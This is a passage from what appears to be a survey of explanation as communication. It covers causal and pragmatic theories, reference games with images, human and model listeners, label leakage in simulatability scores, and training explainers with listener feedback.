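In one of Harding and colleagues' examples, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target, and Bob wants to know which colours of target to buy. He gets a reward only if he buys exactly the colours that the pigeon pecks at. "Because it is red" is a better explanation of the peck than "because it is scarlet", both for identifying the pigeon's rule and for deciding which targets to buy.

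The criteria give different results when the decision doesn't depend on some of the differences between candidates. If Alice says that the fire needed both the thatch and the drought, Bob can identify the right structure with certainty, but this doesn't help him decide about his roof any more than hearing about the thatch alone would. Alice should leave the drought out if mentioning it takes any extra time or effort, even though a listener's test would favor the longer answer.

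The same thing can happen with the classifier that labels a picture "western grebe" because of the water in the background. "There is water in the picture" is a poor clue to the label, but someone needs to know that the classifier relies on water before using it on birds photographed on land. "It has a red eye" is a much better clue, but it could lead that person to trust the classifier when they shouldn't.

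A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which Guo and colleagues use in their analysis of explanations, shows when the choice of criterion makes no difference. If anyone with explainer A's message could reproduce explainer B's from it, perhaps by adding random noise, then an ideal listener does at least as well on average with A in *every* decision problem, including the identification game. If neither explainer's messages can be reproduced from the other's in this way, A is more useful for some decisions and B for others. So a higher identification score guarantees greater usefulness only in special cases, and even then only for a listener who doesn't mind long messages.

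### When the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants

How useful an explanation is depends on who is asking. Harding and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson about a death on the road. A physician attributes the death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. All four describe parts of the same causal history, each useful to a different audience.

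Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener is trying to decide. For such cases Harding and colleagues propose a default decision problem, the *manipulation game*. The listener chooses one variable $X$ to change, and scores a point whenever changing it would change whether the fact $F$ holds. The reward is the average over all the background circumstances $u$ that might have obtained:

$$R(X, M) = \sum_{u} P(u)\cdot \text{Manipulates}(X, F \mid M, u)$$

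Here $M$ is the true causal structure, and "Manipulates" is 1 if some change to $X$ would change $F$ in those circumstances, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs and there is a drought 80% of the time. If a fire requires both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so the roof scores 0.8. Ending the drought makes a difference only to thatched houses, so the drought scores 0.1. If either condition is enough for a fire, the roof matters only when there is no drought and scores 0.2, while the drought matters only for houses without thatch and scores 0.9. Alice should mention the thatch in the first case and the drought in the second.

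In the psychological experiments that Harding and colleagues cite, people likewise tend to name the unusual cause when an outcome needs both causes and the common cause when either is enough. The game accounts for a pattern psychologists had already found, so this is weaker support than a successful new prediction would be, but the formula wasn't adjusted to fit the pattern.

The game also fits much research on the internals of AI models. In one experiment, for example, researchers replaced a model's "Texas" feature with one for California. A researcher can learn which feature to change from an explanation that names it.

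### Informing without explaining

The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave a well-known example of a message that informs without explaining. A cisgender man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knows what the pills do, but not that cisgender men can't get pregnant, will be less surprised that he didn't become pregnant once they hear about the pills. The remark about the pills doesn't explain why he didn't, but it would count as an explanation under Peter Gärdenfors's earlier suggestion that to explain a fact is to give information that would have made it less surprising.

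Harding and colleagues' restriction on "because" deals with this case. The man would not have become pregnant without the pills either, so they are not an actual cause, and "because he takes the pill" is false. Knowing about the pills might be very useful to a doctor about to prescribe a drug that interacts with them, but it still wouldn't explain why the man isn't pregnant. The theory therefore needs causation to determine what counts as an explanation, and usefulness to determine which explanations are better.

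Even with this repair, neither Alice's rule for choosing messages nor the goodness formula requires her to say something true. The restriction only determines what a listener takes "because" to mean. Suppose an AI model flags a scan because of a mark left by the scanner, and the patient happens to have a tumour. An explanation that falsely cites the shape of a shadow might persuade the doctor to order a biopsy that the patient needs. The true explanation might lead the doctor to dismiss the warning, so the formula would give the false explanation the higher score.

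The obvious fix is to allow only true messages, as in the pragmatic reading of the drought answer above. The explanation "western grebe because of its red eye" would then be allowed only if the eye affected the classifier's output. This is the stricter of the two ways to decide whether a message about a prediction is true, and it requires explanations to be faithful as well as useful.

### Is communication a side issue?

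Many philosophers think this approach has the wrong starting point. Michael Strevens holds that a set of causal facts explains an event, and that these facts exist whether or not anyone talks about them. On this view, philosophers of explanation study the conventions of communication only as astronomers might study atmospheric distortion, to see the stars more clearly. Carl Craver takes a similar position, and Potochnik (2016) reports in *Scientific Explanation* that he has referred in conversation to "the dustbin of pragmatics".

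Harding and colleagues reply that the causal facts don't settle which explanations are good. Every event has far more causes than anyone could list, so a good explanation has to be selective. Philosophers have proposed rules for this, such as being brief, using the right level of detail, and telling listeners something they don't know. Harding and colleagues try to derive these rules from the single aim of helping the listener.

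Judging explanations by usefulness also allows for exceptions to the rule that an explanation must cite a cause the listener doesn't know. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether he should also apologize for forgetting Charlie's birthday. If Alice says "because you were late", she names a cause he already knew. Her answer is still useful, because she would have mentioned the birthday if it mattered, and so Bob learns that he needn't bring it up.

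Potochnik goes further and argues that the audience's interests affect which facts explain something. Vampire bats that have fed well share blood with bats that have not. Someone who asks why they share, rather than not sharing, may want to know why sharing helps bats survive, or how bats inherit the trait. The event, the alternative and the causal facts are the same in both cases, but the answer to one question doesn't answer the other. Potochnik says that an answer combining the two would be worse for either audience, because it would suggest that the benefits of sharing depend on how bats inherit the trait.

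Strevens could accept much of this, since who is asking may affect which causes are worth mentioning without affecting whether thatch caused the fire. Harding and colleagues also take their notion of an actual cause from elsewhere, so their theory relies on the kind of facts that interest Strevens. The disagreement seems to be partly about what to call an explanation. The distinction matters in practice for AI, because no experiment on listeners can show whether the water in the background affected the classifier's answer.

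### Correcting the asker's mental model

A "why" question is itself evidence about what the asker believes. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, assume that people ask "why" mainly when something happens that their mental model of the world made unlikely. The explainer first infers what is wrong with that model, using both the question and the earlier events that the person did *not* ask about. The explainer then chooses a statement $u$ to correct it. If the question comes at time $t$, the value of the statement is

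$$V(u) = \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, p(e_{t'} \mid r(m,u))\right]$$

where $m$ is the asker's current model, $r(m,u)$ is the model after hearing $u$, and $e_{t'}$ is what happens at time $t'$. A good explanation therefore makes present and future events less surprising. The discount $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives less weight to events further in the future. From the value, the explainer subtracts a cost for the length of the statement and a "social cost" for telling people things they already know, which can come across as condescending.

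Chandra and colleagues tested the theory on 100 people, using a map of a small town. Alice takes Bob to buy a snack by an unexpected route because, for example, she needs cash or a street is closed. At some point Bob asks why, and participants choose which of four true statements Alice should make. In one of the 15 scenarios, she needs cash and the bank workers are on strike, which fully explains the turn that puzzled Bob. Participants also had her mention that Main Street was closed, because otherwise Bob would be confused again on the way back.

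| Version of the model | Fit to people's choices (r²) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Assumes that Bob expects nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Ignores Bob's future confusion | 0.81 |
| No social cost, but one more level of RSA reasoning | 0.73 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |

Inferring Bob's particular mistake is central to the theory, but it hardly improves the model's fit. The social penalty for redundant statements improves it far more. People avoid such statements when they explain, although they readily say "the white bird" when "the bird" would be enough. The experiment measured only what people thought Alice should say. Nobody played Bob, so it doesn't show whether the chosen explanations would have helped him.

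Chandra and colleagues have applied the idea to programming. In JavaScript, adding two empty lists produces an empty piece of text, which surprises even experts. Their tool searches for a misconception that would lead a programmer to expect something else, and writes an explanation that corrects it. In this case, it explains that the plus sign turns the lists into text and joins them. The tool needs a working model of the mistakes programmers make, and nobody has a comparable model of people's misconceptions about a large neural network.

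### Explanations that people act on

In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people act. They ran four preregistered experiments on 24 maps with hidden treasure. In the first, 50 people who could see each whole map wrote a total of 1,200 explanations to guide someone who could see only their own immediate surroundings.

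To score the explanations, Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1 (70B), to turn each one into a simple program, which a simulated player then followed. The utility of explanation $e$ on map $w$ was

$$U(e,w) = -\alpha\,\text{Replan} - \beta\,\text{Length} + \gamma\,\text{Success}$$

where Replan is how often the player had to go back for a new interpretation, Length is the shortest successful path, and Success is the share of attempts that reached the treasure. Zhou and colleagues then chose a good, a medium and a bad explanation for each map.

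In the second experiment, another 50 people rated how helpful these explanations were. Ratings rose by about 18 points out of 100 with each level of quality. The utility score predicted the ratings well, and the number of words added almost nothing to the prediction. The other two experiments measured behavior. Fifty people looked for the treasure without help and 150 looked for it with an explanation. An explanation shortened the path by 7.7 steps on average, and each higher level of quality shortened it by another 3.7.

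The type of information mattered too. Explanations that only described where the treasure was ("top-left corner") are the closest thing here to referring expressions, and people gave them an average rating of 25. Explanations that only gave instructions averaged 62, and those that did both averaged 64. People also took shorter paths when they had instructions, about 25 steps compared with 34. So telling someone which place to look for may help much less than telling them how to get there.

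People's ratings didn't always match the simulated player's success. They gave high ratings to 15 explanations that the player often failed to follow, and low ratings to 19 that it followed well. The first group averaged 35 words, compared with 17 in the second, and contained exact step counts much more often. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see such detail as conscientious, but a single misread step can send the simulated player the wrong way. It isn't clear which measure to trust. The raters could see the whole map, unlike the people who would have to use the directions, and the simulated player may fail after a mistake that a person would recover from.

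### Choosing what to say and when

In a fast-moving situation, a long explanation of one problem can delay news of the next. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans a series of alerts for a user supervising four drones. The alert "Drone 4 battery level is low" takes three time steps to deliver and a beep takes one, and no other alert can start until the current one ends. The system uses RSA to predict which problem the user will think each alert refers to, given what they already expect. It then searches for the series that gives the user the most accurate beliefs about critical problems over seven time steps.

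In one scenario, four problems arise in quick succession, including a rotor failure. The user already half expects two of the others, a low battery and an altitude problem. A simpler system that ignores the user's expectations describes both of these in full but never describes the rotor failure. The full system says only "battery" and "altitude", and uses the time saved to warn fully about the rotor. Its total reward is 19.1, compared with 13.7 for the simpler system. Over 800 simulated trials, the full system did better than versions that lacked planning, knowledge of the user's beliefs, or both.

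The system combines the two criteria. Usefulness determines which problems deserve an alert, and identification determines how short each alert can be. No people took part in these trials, though, and the system had access to both the users' beliefs and what would happen next. The benefit for real supervisors would depend on how well a system could estimate both.

### How much AI explanations help

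Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies, which found that explanations did not significantly improve people's AI-assisted decisions. They also reanalysed two earlier experiments by measuring the *behavioral value* of an explanation, their term for people's average performance with it minus their average performance without it. This is close to Harding and colleagues' "goodness", averaged over many decisions.

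In the first experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps of the words that mattered to the AI system raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7. Random highlighting contains no information about why the system gave its answer, so that gain must have come from something else, perhaps from people reading the reviews more carefully. An explanation's usefulness is therefore weak evidence that people learned anything from its content, unless the experiment also includes a meaningless explanation for comparison.

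In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues calculate that most of these explanations contained almost no relevant information beyond what people's own judgments reflected. A trial without explanations could have revealed this in advance.

A low score can also result from the listener failing to use the information in an explanation. Guo and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-14B, stand in for a person and judge whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. Qwen3-14B received a piece of text and one to five of the most important features inside the other model. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal judge could use. Qwen3-14B's accuracy improved by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five, so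 most of the useful information in the explanations went unused.

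## Reference games with images

When an explanation does little to help a listener, as happened with Qwen3-14B, the problem could be the explanation or the listener. Games with images make it easier to tell which, because an experimenter can keep the pictures the same and swap the speaker or the listener. Researchers can also compare machine-written descriptions by how often people pick the right picture, or the right object in a picture, and use that success rate as a target for improving them.

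### Choosing captions with a simulated listener

A captioning model learns to write something true about a picture, but that often isn't enough to distinguish the picture from a similar one. In *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, Andreas and Klein (2016) give the example of a picture of an owl. A caption about the owl's hat would be as true as "the owl is sitting in the tree", but only the caption about the tree reliably leads people to choose this picture over the other one. Andreas and Klein wanted a system that prefers such captions, even though the people who wrote its training captions had described each scene on its own.

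They trained two small neural networks on those captions. The speaker writes captions for a single picture, and the simulated listener estimates which of two pictures a caption describes. To describe a target $r$, the speaker writes 100 candidate captions without considering the distractor. The system then scores each caption $d$ and uses the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(d) = p_S(d \mid r)^{\lambda}\; p_L(r \mid d)^{1-\lambda}$$

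Here $p_S$ is the probability that the speaker writes the caption, used to measure fluency, and $p_L$ is the probability that the simulated listener picks the target. This is close to the pragmatic speaker of the RSA model, but with sampled sentences instead of a fixed list of messages.

The weight $\lambda$ on the speaker matters because the simulated listener is imperfect. A system that maximizes only $p_L$ may choose strings of words that lead this particular network to the right answer but don't resemble anything a person would write. People picked the right picture most often at $\lambda = 0$, but they rated those captions as less fluent. Setting $\lambda$ to just 0.02 raised the average fluency rating to 4.8 out of 5, as high as for ordinary captions, and reduced accuracy only slightly. Too much weight on the speaker makes the captions generic. For one pair of pictures, the system chose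 "a hamburger on the ground" at $\lambda = 0$ but "the airplane is in the sky" at $\lambda = 0.2$.

With $\lambda = 0.02$, people using the new method's descriptions picked the right picture 81% of the time, compared with 69% for an earlier technique and 64% for ordinary captions. Chance was 50%, so the new method achieved 62% of the possible improvement over guessing, and the earlier technique achieved 38%. When the two scenes differed in only one object, the new method scored 68% and ordinary captions scored 53%, close to chance. The system also described the same scene differently depending on the distractor, mentioning a baseball bat with one and a snake with another.

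These figures are out of date, since today's models are far more capable than either network. It is still hard to find a simulated listener that responds as people do.

### Listeners who disagree

In *Reasoning about Fine-grained Attribute Phrases using Reference Games* (2017), Su, Wu and colleagues asked people to list differences between two photographs of aeroplanes in short phrases such as "propeller on the nose". The researchers used the phrases to train two speakers, one that saw only the target photograph and one that saw both, and several simulated listeners. The table shows how often one of those listeners and a group of people each chose the right photograph.

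| Source of the phrase | Simulated listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | close to 100% |
| Speaker that saw only the target | 83% | 68% |
| Speaker that saw both photographs | 92% | 82% |

The simulated listener did worse than people on phrases written by people, and better than people on phrases written by a machine. Some of this comes from the scoring, because people could answer "not sure" and a phrase succeeded only if at least two out of three people chose the right photograph. Counting half of the uncertain cases as correct raises the human scores for machine-written phrases to 77% and 88.5%, which are still below the simulated listener's.

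Su and colleagues attribute the difference to people being more cautious. If one photograph shows yellowish grass and the other green grass, simulated listeners accept "concrete" for the yellowish grass, while people tend to find the word unclear. The yellowish grass may well look more like concrete than the green grass does, so a listener can use the word to pick the right photograph even though it is false.

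A listener that is too lenient to judge explanations can still help rank them. Su and colleagues took ten phrases from the speaker that saw only the target and chose the one a simulated listener rated clearest. This raised people's success from 68% to 94%. Like Andreas and Klein, they found that fluency needed almost no weight in the ranking, and they eventually left it out.

*Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* (Corona, Alaniz and Akata, 2019) uses simulated listeners that differ in which visual attributes they understand. When the speaker mentions an attribute that a listener doesn't understand, the listener mostly guesses. The speaker names one attribute per game, finds out only whether the listener chose correctly, and uses the results so far to decide what to mention next. With colour-blind listeners, the speaker began by describing birds with colour attributes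 such as "brown back" and "rufous belly". After 100 games it almost always mentioned shapes or patterns instead, even where colour was the clearest difference between the birds.

The speaker did much worse when it and the listeners used different image-recognition networks, although it still beat a speaker that chose attributes at random. Corona and colleagues compare this mismatch to the difference between human eyes and machines' cameras. No people took part in their experiments, so the results don't show how quickly a system could learn what a person fails to understand.

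A success rate therefore depends on both the speaker and the listener. "Brown back" can help one listener pick out the right bird and be useless to another, even when the bird is the same and the description is true. A high score with a simulated listener is only a prediction about people until someone tests the descriptions on them.

### How vision-language models compare with people

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, tested whether people could find an object in a photograph from a description written by a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. They used 1,485 photographs and eight models. Each model received a photograph with a box around the target and had to write a description that distinguished it from everything else in the photograph. People then saw the photograph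 without the box and clicked on the object they thought the description referred to, or answered that they saw no match or several.

People found the right object from 92% of other people's spoken descriptions and 89% of their written ones. For GPT-4o, the best model, the figure was 60%. It was 83% when the target was the only object of its kind in the photograph, but 48% when there were others. Human descriptions were only about two to three points less successful when there were others. So GPT-4o's descriptions usually identified the kind of object, but often failed to distinguish the target from others of that kind.

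The model's most common fault was ambiguity, with people seeing several possible matches for 24% of its descriptions. Even in the descriptions that worked, about 90% of its words didn't help people find the object, compared with under 10% for human descriptions. Asking for brevity reduced the share of unhelpful words to 53% but also lowered the success rate to 52%. People often mentioned where the object was, while the models relied more on its appearance.

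One of GPT-4o's descriptions has both main faults. It mentions a chocolate cookie's crackled surface and the checkered cloth beneath it, but people said it matched several cookies. Human descriptions of the same cookie included "the largest cookie". An automated listener found the right cookie from GPT-4o's description anyway, possibly because that cookie was the most prominent. Across the experiment, this listener agreed with people only about two-thirds of the time on whether a description worked, so replacing human judges with it would have hidden some faults.

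In other tests, models have trouble as listeners too. Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, report that models struggle with colour descriptions whose meaning depends on the other colours present, although people find the task easy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on increasingly vague descriptions. With images, each step towards vagueness lowered their accuracy by about 16 to 21 percentage points. Replacing the image with text raised GPT-5's accuracy from 58% to 72% but left GPT-5.5's unchanged, which suggests that some of GPT-5's mistakes came from misreading the image, not the description.

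Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, tested listeners on tangrams, abstract silhouettes that people describe with phrases like "guy doing a weird dance move". Six image-matching models picked the right tangram out of twelve 15–39% of the time, compared with 77–80% for people and 8% for chance. All six belong to the older CLIP and SigLIP families, so this is weak evidence about current models. A program that searched the web for images matching the description and compared their shapes with the tangrams did about as well as the best of the six. We can therefore infer little from a correct choice about how the listener made it.

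### Success at the cost of length

Training can make a model better at describing things so that people can identify them, but its effect depends heavily on what it rewards. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, people heard descriptions of objects in photographs and clicked on what they thought each description meant. The table compares human descriptions with those of Molmo, a small vision-language model, before and after different kinds of training.

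| Speaker | People's success | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 words |
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 words |
| Rewarded when a simulated listener chose correctly | 86.0% | 18.1 words |
| Rewarded when a simulated gaze reached the target at any point | 80.0% | 9.5 words |
| Rewarded for each word that drew a simulated gaze closer | 75.5% | 4.0 words |

Rewarding success alone produced the largest gain in success but also made descriptions longer. Rewarding each helpful word brought the length close to a human speaker's but improved success almost not at all. None of the trained models matched people on both measures. Another model, also trained without gaze estimates, described a bowl as "highlighted by a red box", which didn't help the listener because the box marked the target only in the speaker's picture.

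When people refer to the same things repeatedly, they usually become briefer and more accurate. "The one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" soon becomes "the dinosaur". Psychologists call two partners' agreement on how to describe something a *conceptual pact*. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of GPT-5 models on boards of 20 tangram pieces. Pairs lost points for a wrong guess, but the round continued. The GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95.0% of rounds and the people in 99.8%, but the models used about 129 words per round and the people about 21. Two GPT-5 partners also used wording no more alike than two GPT-5 models from different pairs did. The partners seem to have agreed because the same model tends to describe a shape the same way, not because they had settled on a name together.

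*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one partner described 12 baskets and the other had to put them in the right order, over four rounds with the same baskets. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%, while that of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 points per round. The model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order and kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked.

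In a single-round test, GPT-5.2 would have looked as good as a human speaker, or better. But Zeng and colleagues turned its reasoning off so that it would respond quickly. In follow-up tests with reasoning on, pairs of models scored 92 to 100% in the last round. Each setting had at most two runs, too few to establish whether reasoning solves the problem.

Models can be trained to shorten their descriptions. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had models play repeated games with each other and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked. When this speaker described photographs to people, its messages became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15%. A speaker trained only for success became slightly wordier during the game, and one trained only for brevity communicated less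 successfully. If the same holds for explanations, an explainer trained only to help listeners identify the referent could learn to include unnecessary details that make the useful ones harder to find.

### When everyone can see the referent

In these games, unlike in most explanations of a model, the speaker can often see the distractors, which Denamganaï calls *full observability*. The aeroplane experiment gives a rough idea of how much seeing them can matter. The speaker that saw both photographs succeeded with human listeners 82% of the time, compared with 68% for the speaker that saw only the target.

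A more important advantage is that anyone can compare the description with the picture. Zeng and colleagues noticed that a GPT-5.2 model sometimes placed the right basket even though its partner's description was wrong. Andreas and Klein point out that a caption can identify a scene without describing it perfectly, and give "the dog is standing beside jenny" as an example. These cases count as successes, but an observer can still see the mistakes.

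An explanation of a model can be checked only partly, or not at all, by looking at an image. A reader can look for a grebe's red eye in the photograph but can't see whether the classifier used it, and a description of an activation has no photograph to check it against. When such a description leads a listener to the right activation, the experimenter can't tell by looking whether it is true, like "the largest cookie", or false but helpful, like "concrete" for yellowish grass.

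## Guessing a classifier's prediction from its explanation

In a reference game with photographs, listeners can compare the description with each candidate. A listener guessing a classifier's prediction can't do this, because the candidates are only labels and the experimenter hides the input. If listeners could see the input, they could answer "cardinal" for a photograph of a cardinal without reading the explanation. Hiding the input only partly solves this problem, because many explanations consist of pieces of the input.

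Treviso and Martins ran into this difficulty in their explanation game, where the explainer passes on a few words of a text and a simple program guesses the classifier's label. On film reviews, the program guessed correctly 67% of the time from ten random words. Accuracy rose to 86% with the ten words that had the largest gradients, a measure of how strongly a small change to each word affects the output, and to 93% with the ten words to which the classifier gave the most attention. On news articles, however, ten random words gave 92%, presumably because almost any ten words reveal what an article is about. The best explainer scored 98% there. That is about two-thirds of the possible improvement over random words, but the 98% alone would make the explainer look much better than it is.

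Success rose with message length up to a point, then fell. If the message is the whole text, the program classifies the text itself, so the success rate shows only how often the two classifiers agree, not why either gave its answer.

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a program together, so that the explainer learned to send the words that most helped the program guess the classifier's answer. To discourage a trivial code, they banned stopwords, often hid the classifier's answer from the explainer during training, and rewarded the explainer for predicting the classifier's internal state. They then showed people the chosen words in shuffled order. In the sentence-pair task, the classifier judged whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Listeners saw the whole second sentence and a few words of the first.

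| Source of the words | Film reviews: people | Film reviews: program | Sentence pairs: people | Sentence pairs: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the most attention | 89.3% | 93.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Explainer trained with the program | 96.8% | 98.5% | 58.0% | 93.5% |
| Words highlighted by people | – | – | 83.3% | 83.5% |

On film reviews, the jointly trained explainer beat every other method both with people and with the program it was trained with, using fewer than three words on average. On sentence pairs, it did best with the program, which guessed correctly 93.5% of the time, but worst with people. Despite the precautions, the explainer and the program had evidently come to rely partly on signals that people couldn't read, which testing with the program alone would not have revealed.

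The people who highlighted the words in the last row were justifying the *correct* answer and had never seen the classifier. Listeners who saw those words still guessed the classifier's prediction more than four times out of five, so an explainer can score high without knowing anything about the model.

### Label leakage

An explainer can win the game by stating the answer, as in "this is a cardinal because it looks like a cardinal". Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this *label leakage* and propose a score that controls for it. Their listener, a small language model, sees both the input and the explanation, and they measure how much the explanation improves its guesses.

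They have the listener guess three times for each case: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct guess, they count it as leaking. They then work out the average benefit separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and give the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right), \qquad \text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{group } k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big)$$

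Here $\mathbb{1}[\hat y \mid x, e]$ is 1 if the listener guesses the prediction $\hat y$ from the input $x$ and the explanation $e$, and 0 otherwise. Group 1 contains the $n_1$ leaking explanations, and group 0 contains the $n_0$ others.

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak. In those cases the listener's accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, and in the other 10 it falls from 60% to 50%. The raw improvement is 26 percentage points, and all of it comes from the leaking explanations. The adjusted score is (30 − 10)/2, or 10 points.

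Adjusting for leakage changes the ranking of real explainers. With one of Hase and colleagues' systems for sentence pairs, the listener guessed the output 94% of the time, but the adjusted score was −16 points because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the listener. Human explanations scored +4 on the same task and +15 on common-sense questions. The best system, which wrote a separate justification for every possible answer before choosing one, did about as well as people on both tasks.

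A leaking explanation isn't necessarily bad, as Hase and colleagues point out. By this test, 97% of the human explanations of sentence pairs leaked, as did about 85% of those for common-sense questions. The test can't distinguish "it looks like a cardinal" from "it is red, with a pointed crest and a black face", because a listener can name the bird from either.

The score also credits explanations that merely repeat the answer. One common-sense question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with "exhaustion" as an option. The explanation, that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted, gets the highest possible mark because the listener guessed wrong without it and right with it. Equal weighting only limits how much such cases can contribute to the total. An explainer that always states its answer has no non-leaking group, so its score is undefined.

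To check the automated listener, three of the researchers did its task for 600 cases. Their judgments of which explanations leaked agreed moderately well with the listener's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their judgments of which explanations helped agreed less (0.29). Crowd workers who rated the explanations for quality gave higher marks to those that leaked, and leakage predicted their ratings better than anything else in the analysis. Asking people which explanations they like may therefore reward leakage, which the score was designed to control for.

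Hase and colleagues also trained explainers with a reward that includes a penalty for leaking:

$$r = \alpha\, p(\hat y \mid x, e) - (1-\alpha)\, p(\hat y \mid e)$$

The explainer does well if the listener can guess the answer from the input and explanation together, but not from the explanation alone. With a related training method, leakage, where the explanation alone reveals the answer, fell from 86% to 75% for one system on common-sense questions. Only one of the four changes in the leakage-adjusted score was statistically significant.

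The quantity with the minus sign is the listener's confidence in the right label given only the explanation, and the objective in the explanation game is to maximize this same quantity. The two approaches suit different listeners. Someone looking at the photograph already has a good idea of the label and wants to know what led to it, so an explanation that conveys only the label tells them little. If the listener can't see the photograph, the explanation needs to convey the label, but it is hard to make it do so by describing the evidence.

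### Catching leaks without penalizing good descriptions

One remedy is to check whether the explanation gives away the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how useful one model's written reasoning is to another, and removes the credit if the part passed on reveals the answer. The detector uses text patterns for mathematics problems and a language model that reads the reasoning for science and law-school admission questions. Against hand-assigned labels, the detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.82 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, so they miss some leaks or raise false alarms. They would catch "because it looks like a cardinal", but they can't catch an answer conveyed indirectly through details that seem harmless.

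That can happen in concept bottleneck models, which first estimate human-defined concepts, such as "black wings", and then predict the label from those estimates. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that these models often learn to encode additional information about the input in the concept values. For example, a model could output 0.8 for "black wings" on one species and 0.9 on another. A reader would see "black wings: yes" both times, but the model's next stage could use the difference to tell the species apart.

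This kind of leakage is easy to overlook because it may not affect accuracy. To measure it, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how strongly their *true* values correlate with the label, then tries to predict the label from only the least relevant ones. If a bird's leg colour has nothing to do with its species, a classifier that gets only the leg-colour estimate should do badly. If it does better than it would with the true leg colour, the estimate must contain information from elsewhere. The method repeats this comparison with increasing numbers of concepts and averages the differences in performance.

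The same idea could apply to any explanation made of separate claims. The more a listener can guess from claims that should be irrelevant, the less the words mean what they appear to mean.

### Training a speaker to be understood

Feng and Tan proposed training explainers on listeners' reactions but didn't try it. Teneggi and colleagues built such an explainer for image classifiers. The figures below come from the first version of their paper, which they later retitled *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations*.

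Their speaker has to choose claims from a fixed list and mark each one true or false, as in "yellow belly: yes" or "brown upperparts: no", so it can't write "it looks like a cardinal". The list for bird photographs has 312 claims, which people had already checked against each picture. The list for ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday things, has 400 claims, and the one for chest X-rays has 12 medical findings. The speaker works from the classifier's *embedding* of the image, the list of numbers that the classifier also uses to derive its answer.

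Training uses the basic idea of the RSA model, that a speaker should choose words for their effect on the listener, and adds a reward for truth. For each image, the speaker proposes four explanations, and the system ranks each explanation $u$ by

$$\text{score}(u) = \underbrace{\frac{\text{TP} + \gamma\,\text{TN}}{|u|}}_{\text{fidelity}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{P_L(\hat y \mid u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

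TP is the number of claims the speaker correctly marks as true, TN is the number it correctly marks as false, and $|u|$ is the total number of claims. $P_L(\hat y \mid u)$ is the probability a simulated listener assigns to the classifier's prediction after reading the explanation. In the main experiments, $\gamma$ is 0.4, because it is too easy to find features a bird *doesn't* have, and $\alpha$ is 0.2.

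Under these settings, a false claim can be worthwhile, but only if it makes the listener much more likely to choose the right label. In an explanation with six claims, replacing a correct "yes" with a false claim lowers fidelity by 1/6, so the listener's probability of the right label would have to rise by more than 83 percentage points to make up for it. Replacing a correct "no" lowers fidelity by only 0.4/6, so a rise of a little over 33 points is enough.

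The four explanations form six pairs, each with a better explanation $u^+$ and a worse one $u^-$. The speaker learns from the pairs by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{S(u^+)}{S_{\text{ref}}(u^+)} - \beta \log\frac{S(u^-)}{S_{\text{ref}}(u^-)}\right)$$

$S(u)$ is the probability that the speaker now gives that explanation for the image, $S_{\text{ref}}(u)$ is the probability before this round of training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the speaker becomes more likely to give the better explanation and less likely to give the worse one. $\beta$ controls how far the speaker moves from its behaviour before this round. Next, the listener learns to predict the classifier's outputs from the new speaker's explanations. The speaker and listener start as random networks and are trained in turn.

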